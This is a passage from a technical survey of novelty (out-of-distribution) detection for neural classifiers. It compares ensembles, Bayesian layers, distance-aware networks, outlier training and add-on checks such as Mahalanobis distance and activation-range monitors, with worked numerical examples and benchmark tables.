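In classification, the standard measure of an ensemble's disagreement is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network. Suppose we pick one of the networks at random and draw a label from its probabilities. The mutual information is how much the label tells us about which network we picked. In the earlier example of the rare breed, the label identifies the network exactly, which is why the disagreement was 1 bit. For M networks with predictions p₁ to p_M and average prediction p̄, the formula is

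disagreement = (1/M) Σₘ Σᵧ pₘ(y) log [pₘ(y) / p̄(y)]

Aldomà and colleagues argue that the number of networks limits what an ensemble can express. For any label, the average probability cannot be larger than the largest individual probability. It also cannot be smaller than that probability divided by M, since even if every other network gives the label zero, one network still contributes its full share:

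(1/M) maxₘ pₘ(y) ≤ p̄(y) ≤ maxₘ pₘ(y)

Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the labels, with p̄(y) as the weights, gives a band for the total entropy H:

L ≤ H ≤ L + log M, where L = −Σᵧ p̄(y) log maxₘ pₘ(y)

The same inequality limits the disagreement to log M. Because p̄(y) is at least pₘ(y)/M for every network, the ratio inside the logarithm is never greater than M. Five networks reach the limit of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, when each is certain of a different label. The log K limit on entropy also applies to disagreement, so an ensemble that only tells cats from dogs cannot exceed 1 bit, however many networks it has.

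Aldomà and colleagues conclude that disagreement is an unreliable novelty signal because different degrees of novelty may produce similar values. The ceiling alone does not imply this, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three photographs of cats produce disagreements of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 bits and two airplanes produce 1.5 and 2.2 bits. The AUROC is 1, and the ceiling of 2.32 bits makes no difference. Replacing any unbounded positive score s with s/(1 + s) keeps it below 1 and ranks all inputs in the same order.

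A ceiling is a problem if many familiar inputs also score close to it, or if a system needs to know how novel an input is, not just whether it is novel. An ensemble fails more seriously when all its networks classify the airplane as a cat with high confidence, because they then show no disagreement. Adding networks raises the ceiling but doesn't fix this failure if they have all learned the same misleading cue from the same data. Aldomà and colleagues also describe this failure, and it supports their position better than the ceiling does.

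Aldomà and colleagues tested whether familiar and novel inputs overlap in practice, using their five-network ensemble and its test mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers. The house numbers were concentrated among the images with high total entropy, so entropy carried some information about novelty. But many CIFAR-10 photographs also had high entropy, and the networks did not disagree systematically more on the house numbers than on the photographs.

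Disagreement also rose steadily with the average entropy of the individual networks, although textbooks treat the two as separate kinds of uncertainty. Aldomà and colleagues investigated this by swapping up to half of the cat and dog labels in the training set, which should add aleatoric uncertainty. The average entropy did rise while the average disagreement stayed about the same, but images with a higher average entropy still tended to have higher disagreement. A novelty check based on disagreement can therefore flag an ambiguous photograph of a familiar animal as novel.

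The ensemble was even worse at telling the two groups apart when CIFAR-10 images distorted by random noise replaced the house numbers. Missing these images did less harm, though, because their known labels still applied and accuracy fell less.

A weakness of the experiment is that the networks classified only about 68% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Networks that get almost a third of familiar images wrong ought to be uncertain about many of them, which makes any detector based on uncertainty look bad. Better networks might separate familiar from novel images more clearly. But Aldomà and colleagues cite a benchmark by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) in which aleatoric measures also detected novel inputs better than epistemic ones, so the pattern is not unique to their small networks.

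### Does the warning fade as training data grow?

Epistemic uncertainty is, by definition, uncertainty that more training data reduces. Li and colleagues argue that this alone rules it out as a measure of novelty. With unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior would narrow to a single setting of the weights, and the disagreement would be zero for every input, including novel ones such as airplanes.

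They illustrated the argument with a network trained on ImageNet. They kept its features fixed and trained a new Bayesian last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, approximating the posterior with a normal distribution. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and the model became worse at detecting novel inputs, until it was close to an ordinary network with a single set of weights.

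The training data may never determine some of the weights, although the general argument assumes that they eventually determine all of them. In the formula for A, a training point reduces uncertainty only about the weights of features that are active at that point. If a feature is zero for every picture of a cat or a dog, its weight keeps the full prior variance of 1/α even after a million pictures. A picture of an airplane that activates this feature would still cause disagreement, but one that activates only the features of cats and dogs would cause less and less as the data grew.

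*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proposed a Bayesian last layer to address a different problem, the proven tendency of a ReLU network's confidence to approach 1 far from the data. The previous section's one-dimensional example shows why it can help. There, the logit gap was 0.5x and the confidence at x = 20 was 0.99995. Now suppose the slope is uncertain, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Far from the data, almost every possible slope gives a probability close to 1 or close to 0, so the average confidence approaches the probability that the slope is positive, which is 0.84.

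The confidence no longer approaches 1, but it is still not a good novelty score. The averaged confidence is only about 0.70 at x = 2, in the middle of the training data, so the distant input would still look more familiar under a confidence threshold. Disagreement works better here because it rises from about 0.1 bits at x = 2 to about 0.5 bits at x = 20.

Both improvements depend on a wide posterior. A hundred times as much data would typically reduce the standard deviation of the slope to about 0.05. Nearly all plausible slopes would then be positive, the confidence far from the data would again be almost exactly 1, and the disagreement there would almost vanish. This is consistent with the decline Li and colleagues observed.

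If so, Bayesian methods should be most useful when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested them with at most 5,000 training images. They compared Bayesian and ordinary versions of the same type of network on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. For each they used four sets of novel images, such as clothing and unfamiliar alphabets for the digit networks. The average AUROC over the four sets was:

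| Training images | Entropy, ordinary network | Total entropy, Bayesian network | Disagreement, Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 digits | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 digits | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 digits | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 5,000 photographs | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

On digits, the Bayesian network was far better at detecting novelty at every dataset size. With 500 images it was also the better classifier (93% accuracy against 84%), which could explain part of its advantage. With 5,000 images the accuracies were almost equal (98% and 97%), but its AUROC was still much higher.

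The Bayesian scores improved as the training set grew, the opposite of the trend Li and colleagues reported. This may be because Raina and Schmah trained the whole network on the digits, so more data could also improve its features. Their ordinary network improved too. Li and colleagues kept the features fixed, so more data could only narrow the posterior. The digit experiments also stop at 5,000 images, a small part of MNIST, so they don't rule out a decline with larger training sets.

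On photographs, the advantage nearly disappeared. Both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the ordinary one reached 0.90. The Bayesian network's total entropy scored only 0.01 higher. Disagreement did much worse than the entropy of a single ordinary network, although in theory it should respond most directly to novelty. The best score, 0.93, came from averaging the logits over the posterior and taking the largest, which does not measure disagreement. The Bayesian predictions were also slower, taking 0.03 to 0.12 seconds compared with 0.002 to 0.03, because each averaged 500 samples from the posterior.

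Raina and Schmah attribute the poor result for disagreement to the simple prior they used for the photographs. On digits, where they used a more flexible prior, disagreement did almost as well as total entropy. They also changed the images, the network and the starting weights, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the prior. Still, their explanation fits D'Angelo and Henning's argument that uncertainty away from the data depends on the prior. Using a Bayesian method does not guarantee that disagreement will detect novelty, so an engineer would have to test it with the network, prior and kinds of novel input that matter for the system.

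## Can a network be trained so that its own uncertainty signals novelty?

A designer can change a network's architecture so that uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, or show the network examples of novel inputs during training and penalize confidence on them. Either approach can work with a single network, so it avoids much of the computation an ensemble requires. Both have to overcome the tendency of classifiers to discard the information that would reveal an input as novel.

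### Feature collapse

A classifier only needs features that separate its own labels, so training doesn't require it to represent what distinguishes a new class from them. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. A novelty score based on distances between features had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance.

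A network can map a new kind of input to the same features as a familiar one, which researchers call feature collapse. Suppose a network distinguishes cats from trucks only by the amount of fur, which is 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for trucks. A dog also has a value of 0.9. The dog then has the same logits, softmax confidence and distances in feature space as a cat, so no score computed from that feature can tell them apart.

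Larger networks keep more information but still lose some. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of novel ones. Designers could not build a real detector this way, because they would need the novel images in advance. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might remove part of it.

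### Networks that preserve distance

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, started from the fact that training data contain no information about the labels of novel inputs. They asked which prediction minimizes the worst possible error. For K labels and the usual measures of error, the answer is

p(y|x) = p(y|x, familiar) × p(familiar) + (1/K) × p(novel)

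If the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.88 but the input has only a 0.1 probability of being familiar, the best probability for cat is 0.88 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Smyth's formula for antenna faults is similar, except that it assigns the remaining probability to an "unknown" state instead of spreading it over the known labels. To follow this rule, a network has to estimate, at least implicitly, the probability that the input is familiar. An ordinary classifier doesn't do this, because its confidence depends on the input's distance from the boundaries between classes, not from the training data.

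Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), changes both the hidden layers and the output layer. The hidden layers, which turn an input x into features h(x), should roughly preserve distances:

L₁ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The lower limit prevents feature collapse. The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a large change in the features.

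SNGP applies this to residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, x + g(x). Spectral normalization scales down the weights of g if they could stretch a distance by more than a chosen factor c. If c is less than 1, the correction can cancel at most a fraction c of the distance between two inputs, so the layer multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.5, two images that are 10 units apart stay at least 5 units apart after one layer. After ten layers, the guaranteed minimum is about 0.01 units, although the actual distance may shrink much less.

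Another difficulty is that spectral normalization preserves straight-line distance between inputs, which for images means differences between pixel values. Two photographs of the same cat in different positions can be farther apart by this measure than photographs of a cat and a dog in the same pose.

For the output layer, SNGP uses a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, whose uncertainty rises with distance from the training examples. The exact calculation is too expensive for large datasets, so SNGP replaces the kernel with a list Φ of cosine functions of the features, with random settings that stay fixed. It then computes

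variance of a logit at x = Φ(x)ᵀ [I + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Φ(xᵢ)Φ(xᵢ)ᵀ]⁻¹ Φ(x)

where pᵢ is the probability the network gives that label for training example i. This is the formula of Williams and colleagues with α = 1 and pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in place of β. A large variance makes the averaged probabilities more equal, so the network's own predictions become less confident.

Because of the weights pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance depends on more than distance. Suppose Φ(x) has length 1 and n training examples have exactly the same features as x. The variance is then 1/(1 + n·p(1 − p)), which is 1 when n = 0. A hundred examples with p = 0.5 reduce it to 0.04, but a hundred with p = 0.99 reduce it only to 0.50. A familiar input can therefore keep a fairly large variance if the network classifies its neighbors with high confidence. The version of SNGP in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025)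 omits these weights, so every training example counts equally.

### Measuring distance in the features

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) replaces the softmax layer with one central point per class in feature space. The score for each class falls from 1 toward 0 as the input's features move away from that class's point, so an input far from every point counts as uncertain. A penalty during training discourages the network from shrinking or stretching distances too much.

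Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, point out that DUQ cannot separate ambiguity from novelty. A blurred picture that could be a cat or a dog lies between the two central points and far from both, so it gets a score much like an airplane's. They proposed a simpler method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which works as follows:

1. Train a residual network with spectral normalization and an ordinary softmax layer.
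2. Pass the training set through the finished network once and fit a normal distribution to the features of each class.
3. For a new input with features z, compute the density q(z) = Σ q(z|y) q(y), the sum of the class densities weighted by how common each class is.
4. If the density is low, treat the input as novel and disregard the softmax output. If it is high, use the entropy of the softmax output to measure ambiguity.

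DDU's density score is an explicit novelty check because it ignores the predicted label, although Mukhoti and colleagues call it epistemic uncertainty. Unlike a check added to an existing classifier, it relies on a change to how the classifier is trained. SNGP also measures distance in feature space, but it uses the result to adjust the predicted probabilities, so its uncertainty is native. An engineer can set separate thresholds for novelty and ambiguity with DDU, whereas the entropy of SNGP's predictions mixes the two.

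Mukhoti and colleagues also argue for keeping the density separate from the classifier, because the parameters that best describe where the features lie are generally not the ones that best predict the labels. A single mixture of normal distributions therefore usually cannot do both well.

They compared the methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with three sources of novel images. The AUROC values were:

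| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Total entropy, five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU used a single network, performed about as well as the ensemble, and lost no accuracy. DUQ lost more than a percentage point of accuracy, and its training failed altogether on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

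AUROC values were much lower on ImageNet-O, a difficult set of novel images for ImageNet classifiers. With a ResNet-50, a common residual network, DDU's AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for softmax entropy. With VGG-16, an older design without residual connections, DDU fell to 0.52, below the 0.57 for disagreement among three networks. This fits the idea that feature density only works in networks that preserve distance, though the two designs also differ in other ways.

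### Later tests of distance-aware networks

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested DUQ, SNGP, DDU and related methods, including one of their own. The methods detected novel inputs well, but when images changed gradually, for example through increasing distortion, many gave poorly calibrated uncertainty, so high uncertainty was a poor guide to whether a prediction was wrong. For some methods, strengthening the constraint on the features had little effect on novelty detection, which casts doubt on whether the constraint explains the good results.

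*Density-Softmax* (2023), which proposes a rival to SNGP, compared existing methods on artificial data and found that only SNGP's uncertainty reflected distance from the training data. Even so, SNGP's uncertainty was zero for about half of the novel points.

More recently, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared 23 methods using a common set of tools. They divided the novel images into "near" sets, which resemble the training classes, and "far" sets, which do not. The AUROC values for the distance-aware methods were:

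| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | not reported | not reported |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

SNGP did worse than an ordinary network in all four comparisons. DDU again roughly matched the ensemble on CIFAR-10, but it was far worse than the ordinary network on the near ImageNet sets. SNGP was also worse than the ordinary network at ranking its ImageNet predictions so that a system could reject the likely errors. Its accuracy, averaged over all rejection rates, was 0.892, compared with 0.927.

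These results conflict with the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), which describes SNGP as one of the strongest single-model methods and equal to an ensemble at detecting novelty. Different scoring methods may explain part of the conflict. Hofman and colleagues used the disagreement among 100 samples from SNGP's output layer, while Mukhoti and colleagues used total entropy, which often works better on standard image sets. Hofman and colleagues also allowed spectral norms of up to 6, and a limit above 1 does not guarantee that a residual layer preserves distance.

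The ImageNet networks also started from pretrained weights, so the constraint may have come too late to restore information the features had already lost. That cannot explain the CIFAR-10 results, because those networks were trained from scratch. Whatever the cause, an engineer cannot assume that a distance-aware design will detect novelty better than an ordinary network.

### Training on outliers

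The ordinary training loss ignores airplanes if the training set contains only cats and dogs. Outlier exposure adds a second set of images, the outliers, and penalizes any prediction on them that is not evenly spread over the labels:

loss = average of −log p(correct label) on training data + α × average of −(1/K) Σ log p(y) on outliers

The constant α sets the weight of the second term. With two labels, an airplane that gets probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has a penalty of 2.31 before weighting, and one that gets 0.5 and 0.5 has the minimum, 0.69. Training therefore pushes the network toward even probabilities on the outliers. The designer hopes the network will respond the same way to other novel inputs.

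Outlier exposure can improve detection considerably. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, used 300,000 random images as outliers and tested on six other sets. Outlier exposure reduced the average FPR@95 from 51% to 12% for CIFAR-10 networks and from 77% to 60% for CIFAR-100 networks.

Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure can seriously reduce classification accuracy. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without it, using images from other classes as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the novel datasets, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. But accuracy fell on the normal test set, and it dropped by more than 10% under covariate shift. The shifted images, which included distorted CIFAR-10 photographs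 and pictures of the same classes from other collections, still had correct labels.

This is probably because the extra loss term trains the network to be uncertain about a wide variety of images, some of which share features with unusual pictures of familiar classes. The experiment covers one small network and one set of outliers, so the drop in accuracy may be larger or smaller in other systems. The result still shows that engineers should measure accuracy on shifted data as well as novelty detection before adopting the method.

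Rashid and colleagues obtained a more favorable result when they measured calibration instead of accuracy. Among the methods they compared, training with outlier exposure gave the lowest calibration errors on distorted CIFAR-10 images. The two findings are compatible because a better-calibrated network can still make more mistakes. For example, a network with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy is better calibrated than one with 90% confidence and 75% accuracy, but it is wrong more often.

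### Low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need a collection of outlier photographs. They made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or choosing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. Simply penalizing high confidence on these images reduced confidence on similar noise, but a search among slightly altered versions of the noise could usually find an image that the network classified with near certainty.

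Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) includes this search in training. For each noise image, it takes 40 small steps toward higher confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then penalizes the network's confidence on the resulting image. After this training, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on the altered noise was 0.11, compared with 1.00 for an ordinary network and 0.99 for one trained on noise without the search.

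The effect on real images depended on what they showed. The table gives the FPR@95 for several kinds of novel images:

| Training data | Novel images | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 12.1% | 0.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 78.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 66.7% | 67.7% |

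ACET helped greatly with clothing and house numbers but hardly at all with other everyday photographs. Test error changed little, from 0.51% to 0.66% on digits and from 8.87% to 8.44% on CIFAR-10, so the main drawback is the search during training. Hein and colleagues did not report accuracy under covariate shift, where outlier exposure did the most harm in Li and colleagues' experiment.

In the earlier test with scaled-up noise, ACET raised the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 network but did not change it for the CIFAR-100 network. The benefit was clearer after clipping the images to valid pixel values. The ACET version of the CIFAR-10 network stayed above 95% confidence on only 3.4% of the clipped images, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary version.

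### Adding a "none of these" class

A cat and dog classifier can also have a third label, "neither", which it learns from outliers. The probability the network assigns to this label serves as a novelty score. Unlike outlier exposure, this lets the network distinguish an airplane from an ambiguous animal, whose probability is split between cat and dog.

Li and colleagues tested how well such a label generalizes. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and then tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. The network recognized bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as novel, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A designer who knows what kinds of novel input to expect can collect suitable examples, but Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic for applications such as autonomous driving, where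 each novelty may be different.

An ordinary extra class also fails far from the training data. In a ReLU network its logit is one more linear function, so it is the largest logit in some directions but not in others. Suppose that a feature g keeps growing in one direction, where the logit for cat is 2g and the logit for "neither" is g. The probability that the network assigns to cat then approaches 1.

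Rashid and colleagues proposed a construction called PreLoad that prevents this. It computes the extra logit from the squares of the features:

logit for "neither" = Σⱼ wⱼ gⱼ(x)² + b, with every wⱼ greater than zero

The other logits grow at most in proportion to the features, so the squared terms eventually overtake them. For example, let the logit for cat be 2g and the logit for "neither" be 0.1g² − 5. At g = 2 they are 4 and −4.6, and the network outputs "cat". At g = 20 they are 40 and 35, which still gives cat a probability of about 0.99. At g = 30 they are 60 and 85, and the network outputs "neither". The guarantee applies in the limit and does not specify how far away the change occurs.

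For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues prove that "neither" becomes the most probable label in almost every direction, under a condition similar to the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem. For other networks, they prove only that confidence in a known label does not approach 1, which still allows a confidence of 0.99. They also point out that layer normalization, which is common and keeps features within a fixed range, already prevents confidence from approaching 1. None of this solves feature collapse, because if an airplane and a cat have the same features, they also have the same squared features.

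In a test with random inputs scaled up by a factor of 10,000, both PreLoad and DDU had an FPR@95 of zero for every training set. Outlier exposure accepted all the scaled inputs in the CIFAR-10 test, and the ordinary extra class gave very different results from one training run to the next. On more realistic novel inputs, the average FPR@95 was:

| Training data | Ordinary network | DDU | Outlier exposure | Ordinary extra class | PreLoad |
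|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10.9% | 47.7% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| House numbers | 23.7% | 8.0% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 38.0% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 66.0% | 60.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

DDU was trained without outliers, so the comparison does not show that density is a worse measure of novelty. PreLoad and the ordinary extra class performed about equally well here, which suggests that the outliers produced most of the improvement on realistic images. The squared features matter mainly when inputs can become very large, as a faulty sensor's readings might, and less for a camera whose pixel values have a fixed maximum.

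## How do separate novelty checks work?

An engineer can also leave a trained network unchanged and add a component that compares each input with the training data. Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that retraining is often not feasible, because the best networks are pretrained on large datasets that may not be public. An add-on check gives each input a novelty score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Checks differ in whether they use the raw input or the network's features, and in what they store from the training data.

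Setting the threshold requires only familiar data. An engineer can, for example, score 1,000 familiar inputs that weren't used to build the check, sort the scores from low to high, and set the threshold at the 950th. About 5% of familiar inputs will then trigger a false alarm. Training examples would score too low because the check already fits them.

The 5% false-alarm rate is a benchmark convention and would be too high for many systems. For a camera that records 30 frames a second, it would produce 5,400 false alarms an hour. To allow only one an hour, the threshold must accept 107,999 of every 108,000 familiar frames, and 1,000 examples are too few to estimate such a threshold. A threshold that lenient also accepts more novel inputs.

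### Density of the input

Bishop's approach was to estimate the input density p(x) and treat a low value as a sign of novelty. One way to do this is with a Gaussian mixture, which describes the density as a weighted sum of K normal distributions:

p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K)

The check stores a weight π, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ for each component, and computes the weighted sum of the component densities for each input. Suppose a pressure sensor reads about 20 when a pump is idle and about 60 when it is running, each with a standard deviation of 5, and the pump spends half its time in each state. A reading of 40 is the average of all the training data, but its density is about 1,500 times lower than the density at 20. The mixture flags this reading, while a check that measured distance from the overall average would treat it as normal.

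This works for a few sensors but not for images. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so a single covariance matrix has 4.7 million distinct entries. Engineers therefore use generative neural networks to model images. One type, the normalizing flow, reversibly transforms the input x into a list of numbers u that should follow a standard normal distribution. The density is then

log p(x) = log N(u; 0, I) + log |det(∂u/∂x)|

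The last term corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around x. The system has to store this second network and run it on every input.

Simple images can receive a high density even when they are novel, because their pixels are easy to predict from one another. A likelihood ratio compensates for this by comparing the model with a background model p₀, trained on a broader collection of images:

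familiarity = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

For example, suppose a model trained on cats gives a cat photograph a log density of −3,000 and a photograph of clear sky −1,000. By density alone, the sky looks more familiar. If the background model gives them −3,200 and −900, the log ratios are 200 for the cat and −100 for the sky, so the cat correctly ranks as more familiar. The system needs two generative models, and its results depend on the choice of background images.

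### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. Engineers train it on familiar data and use the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction as the novelty score. They expect unfamiliar inputs to get higher scores, because the code has room only for patterns that are common in the training data.

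If two temperature sensors normally agree, a simple autoencoder can store their average as the code and output it twice. Readings of 10.0 and 10.2 become 10.1 and 10.1, a total squared error of 0.02. If one sensor fails and the readings are 10 and 14, the reconstruction is 12 and 12, and the error is 8. But readings of 100 and 100 have an error of zero, even if the training data never went above 20. This autoencoder detects a broken relationship between the sensors but misses extreme values that preserve the relationship, while a density model would flag both.

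An autoencoder doesn't need labels or access to the classifier. The main drawback is having to store a second network and run it on each input. The designer also has to choose the length of the code. If the code is too short, the autoencoder reconstructs familiar inputs poorly, and if the code is too long, the autoencoder may reconstruct novel inputs as well as familiar ones.

### Distance in feature space

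The Mahalanobis check measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of each class. It stores the mean μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class means. For an input with features z, it computes

d_c = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

and uses the smallest d_c as the novelty score. The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where familiar inputs vary a lot and for more where they vary little.

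Suppose a network has two features, one for whiskers and one for fur. Over the training pictures of cats, both average 5 with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, because close-ups show more of both. If an input's features differ from the averages by a and b, the formula becomes

d = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

Consider a close-up of a cat and a picture of a seal, which has prominent whiskers but little visible fur:

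| Picture | Whiskers, fur | Euclidean distance from the mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a cat | 7, 7 | 2.83 | 4.4 |
| Seal | 6, 4 | 1.41 | 10.0 |

If the cats' features follow a normal distribution, a threshold that accepts 95% of cats is about 2.67 for Euclidean distance and 5.99 for squared Mahalanobis distance. The Euclidean check accepts the seal and rejects the cat. The Mahalanobis check does the opposite, because cats with unusually high values for both features are much more common than cats with a high value for one and a low value for the other.

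Real features often do not follow a normal distribution. Müller and Hein found that in many networks the length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) varies much more than Mahalanobis checks assume. They also found that inputs with short feature vectors get low novelty scores even when they are unfamiliar. Plain black or single-color images often have short feature vectors, so Mahalanobis checks can miss them.

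This also makes detection performance hard to predict from a network's accuracy. On NINCO, a manually checked set of novel images for ImageNet classifiers, a network with 87.1% accuracy had an FPR@95 of 58.2%, while one with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR@95 of 31.3%. Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ addresses the problem by dividing each feature vector by its length before computing the means and covariance. It consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet networks.

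Relative Mahalanobis distance is a likelihood ratio for features. It fits one more normal distribution to the whole training set, ignoring the labels, and subtracts the distance to that distribution from the distance to the nearest class. A feature that is unusual for every class then has less influence on the score.

Nearest-neighbor distance can be used without assuming that the data have a particular shape. The check stores the features of the training examples and measures the distance from a new input to the k-th nearest training example in feature space. Suppose the features of familiar inputs form a ring of radius 3. An input at the center coincides with their mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, but its nearest neighbor is 3 units away.

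This flexibility requires much more memory. For a network with 1,024 features and 1,000 classes, the Mahalanobis check stores about 2.1 million numbers. A nearest-neighbor check that keeps the features of all 1.2 million ImageNet training images stores about 1.2 billion. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on batches of 200 images, nearest-neighbor search could increase the running time by orders of magnitude, while maximum softmax added almost nothing.

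### Recording the range of activations

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, proposed a runtime monitor that records the range of values each neuron takes during training. It works as follows:

1. Run the training examples through the finished network and record the outputs of one or more layers near the end, keeping only correctly classified examples.
2. Divide the recorded outputs for each class into clusters.
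3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These limits define a box.
4. For a new input, take the predicted class and check whether the layer's output falls inside one of that class's boxes. If it does not, issue a warning.

In one example, the monitor watches a layer with two neurons. For one class, the first neuron's training values range from 0 to 0.04 and the second's from 0.27 to 0.39. When the network assigns a new input to this class, the monitor accepts the prediction if the neurons output 0.02 and 0.35, but issues a warning if they output 0.20 and 0.35.

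The basic monitor has no score threshold, but engineers can enlarge its boxes to reduce false alarms. In a test on digits with five known and five unknown classes, enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 removed all false alarms. A traffic-sign dataset had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few to cover the normal range, so Henzinger and colleagues used fewer clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

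A box stores only two numbers per neuron, however large the training set is. On a laptop, the monitor checked several layers in less than a millisecond per image. An earlier design that recorded only whether each neuron was on or off ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons because it stored combinations of neurons as a logical formula.

Boxes can miss novel inputs because they limit each neuron separately. If the cats in the earlier example have values between 3 and 7 for both features, the seal at 6 and 4 is inside the box. Henzinger and colleagues also tried "octagons", which add limits on the sums and differences of each pair of neurons. An octagon would reject the seal if no training cat had features that differed by 2 or more. On digits, however, octagons took 121 seconds to check the test set. Boxes in four layers took 2 seconds, detected more novelties and raised fewer false alarms.

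Each box must contain every example used to build it, so a single odd training image can stretch a box and make the monitor accept a wider range of inputs. Clustering may limit this effect by giving that image a small box of its own. A Mahalanobis check is less sensitive to one odd image because it averages over all the training images.

### The dependence problem

A novelty check that uses the network's features can only detect differences that those features represent. If feature collapse gives a dog the same features as a cat, the classifier will mistake the dog for a cat and the check will miss the error. This is a serious weakness because the check is meant to catch the classifier's mistakes.

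A check on the raw input avoids this dependence but can't separate differences that matter from those that don't. Suppose a new camera raises all 3,072 pixel values in an image by 0.1. The squared distance from the original image is then 30.7. A small unfamiliar object that changes 300 of those values by 0.3 gives a squared distance of 27. A pixel-distance check would therefore rate the harmless change in brightness as slightly more novel than the object.

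A novelty check trained without labels can also make the opposite mistake and treat a novel input as familiar. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes "adjacent" novelty, in which familiar and novel inputs overlap as much as possible, such as the same face with different expressions. If the classifier is meant to recognize expressions, a new expression is a new class. An autoencoder trained on faces may still reconstruct it well, because almost everything else in the picture is familiar.

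In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) measured how much information about novelty the features contain. They used networks that predict physical properties of materials, such as stiffness, from the arrangement of their atoms. In each test, the novel materials differed from the training set in composition or crystal structure. For example, a network might be trained without nitrides and then tested on them. The tests covered 15 detectors in 264 combinations of network, task and type of novelty.

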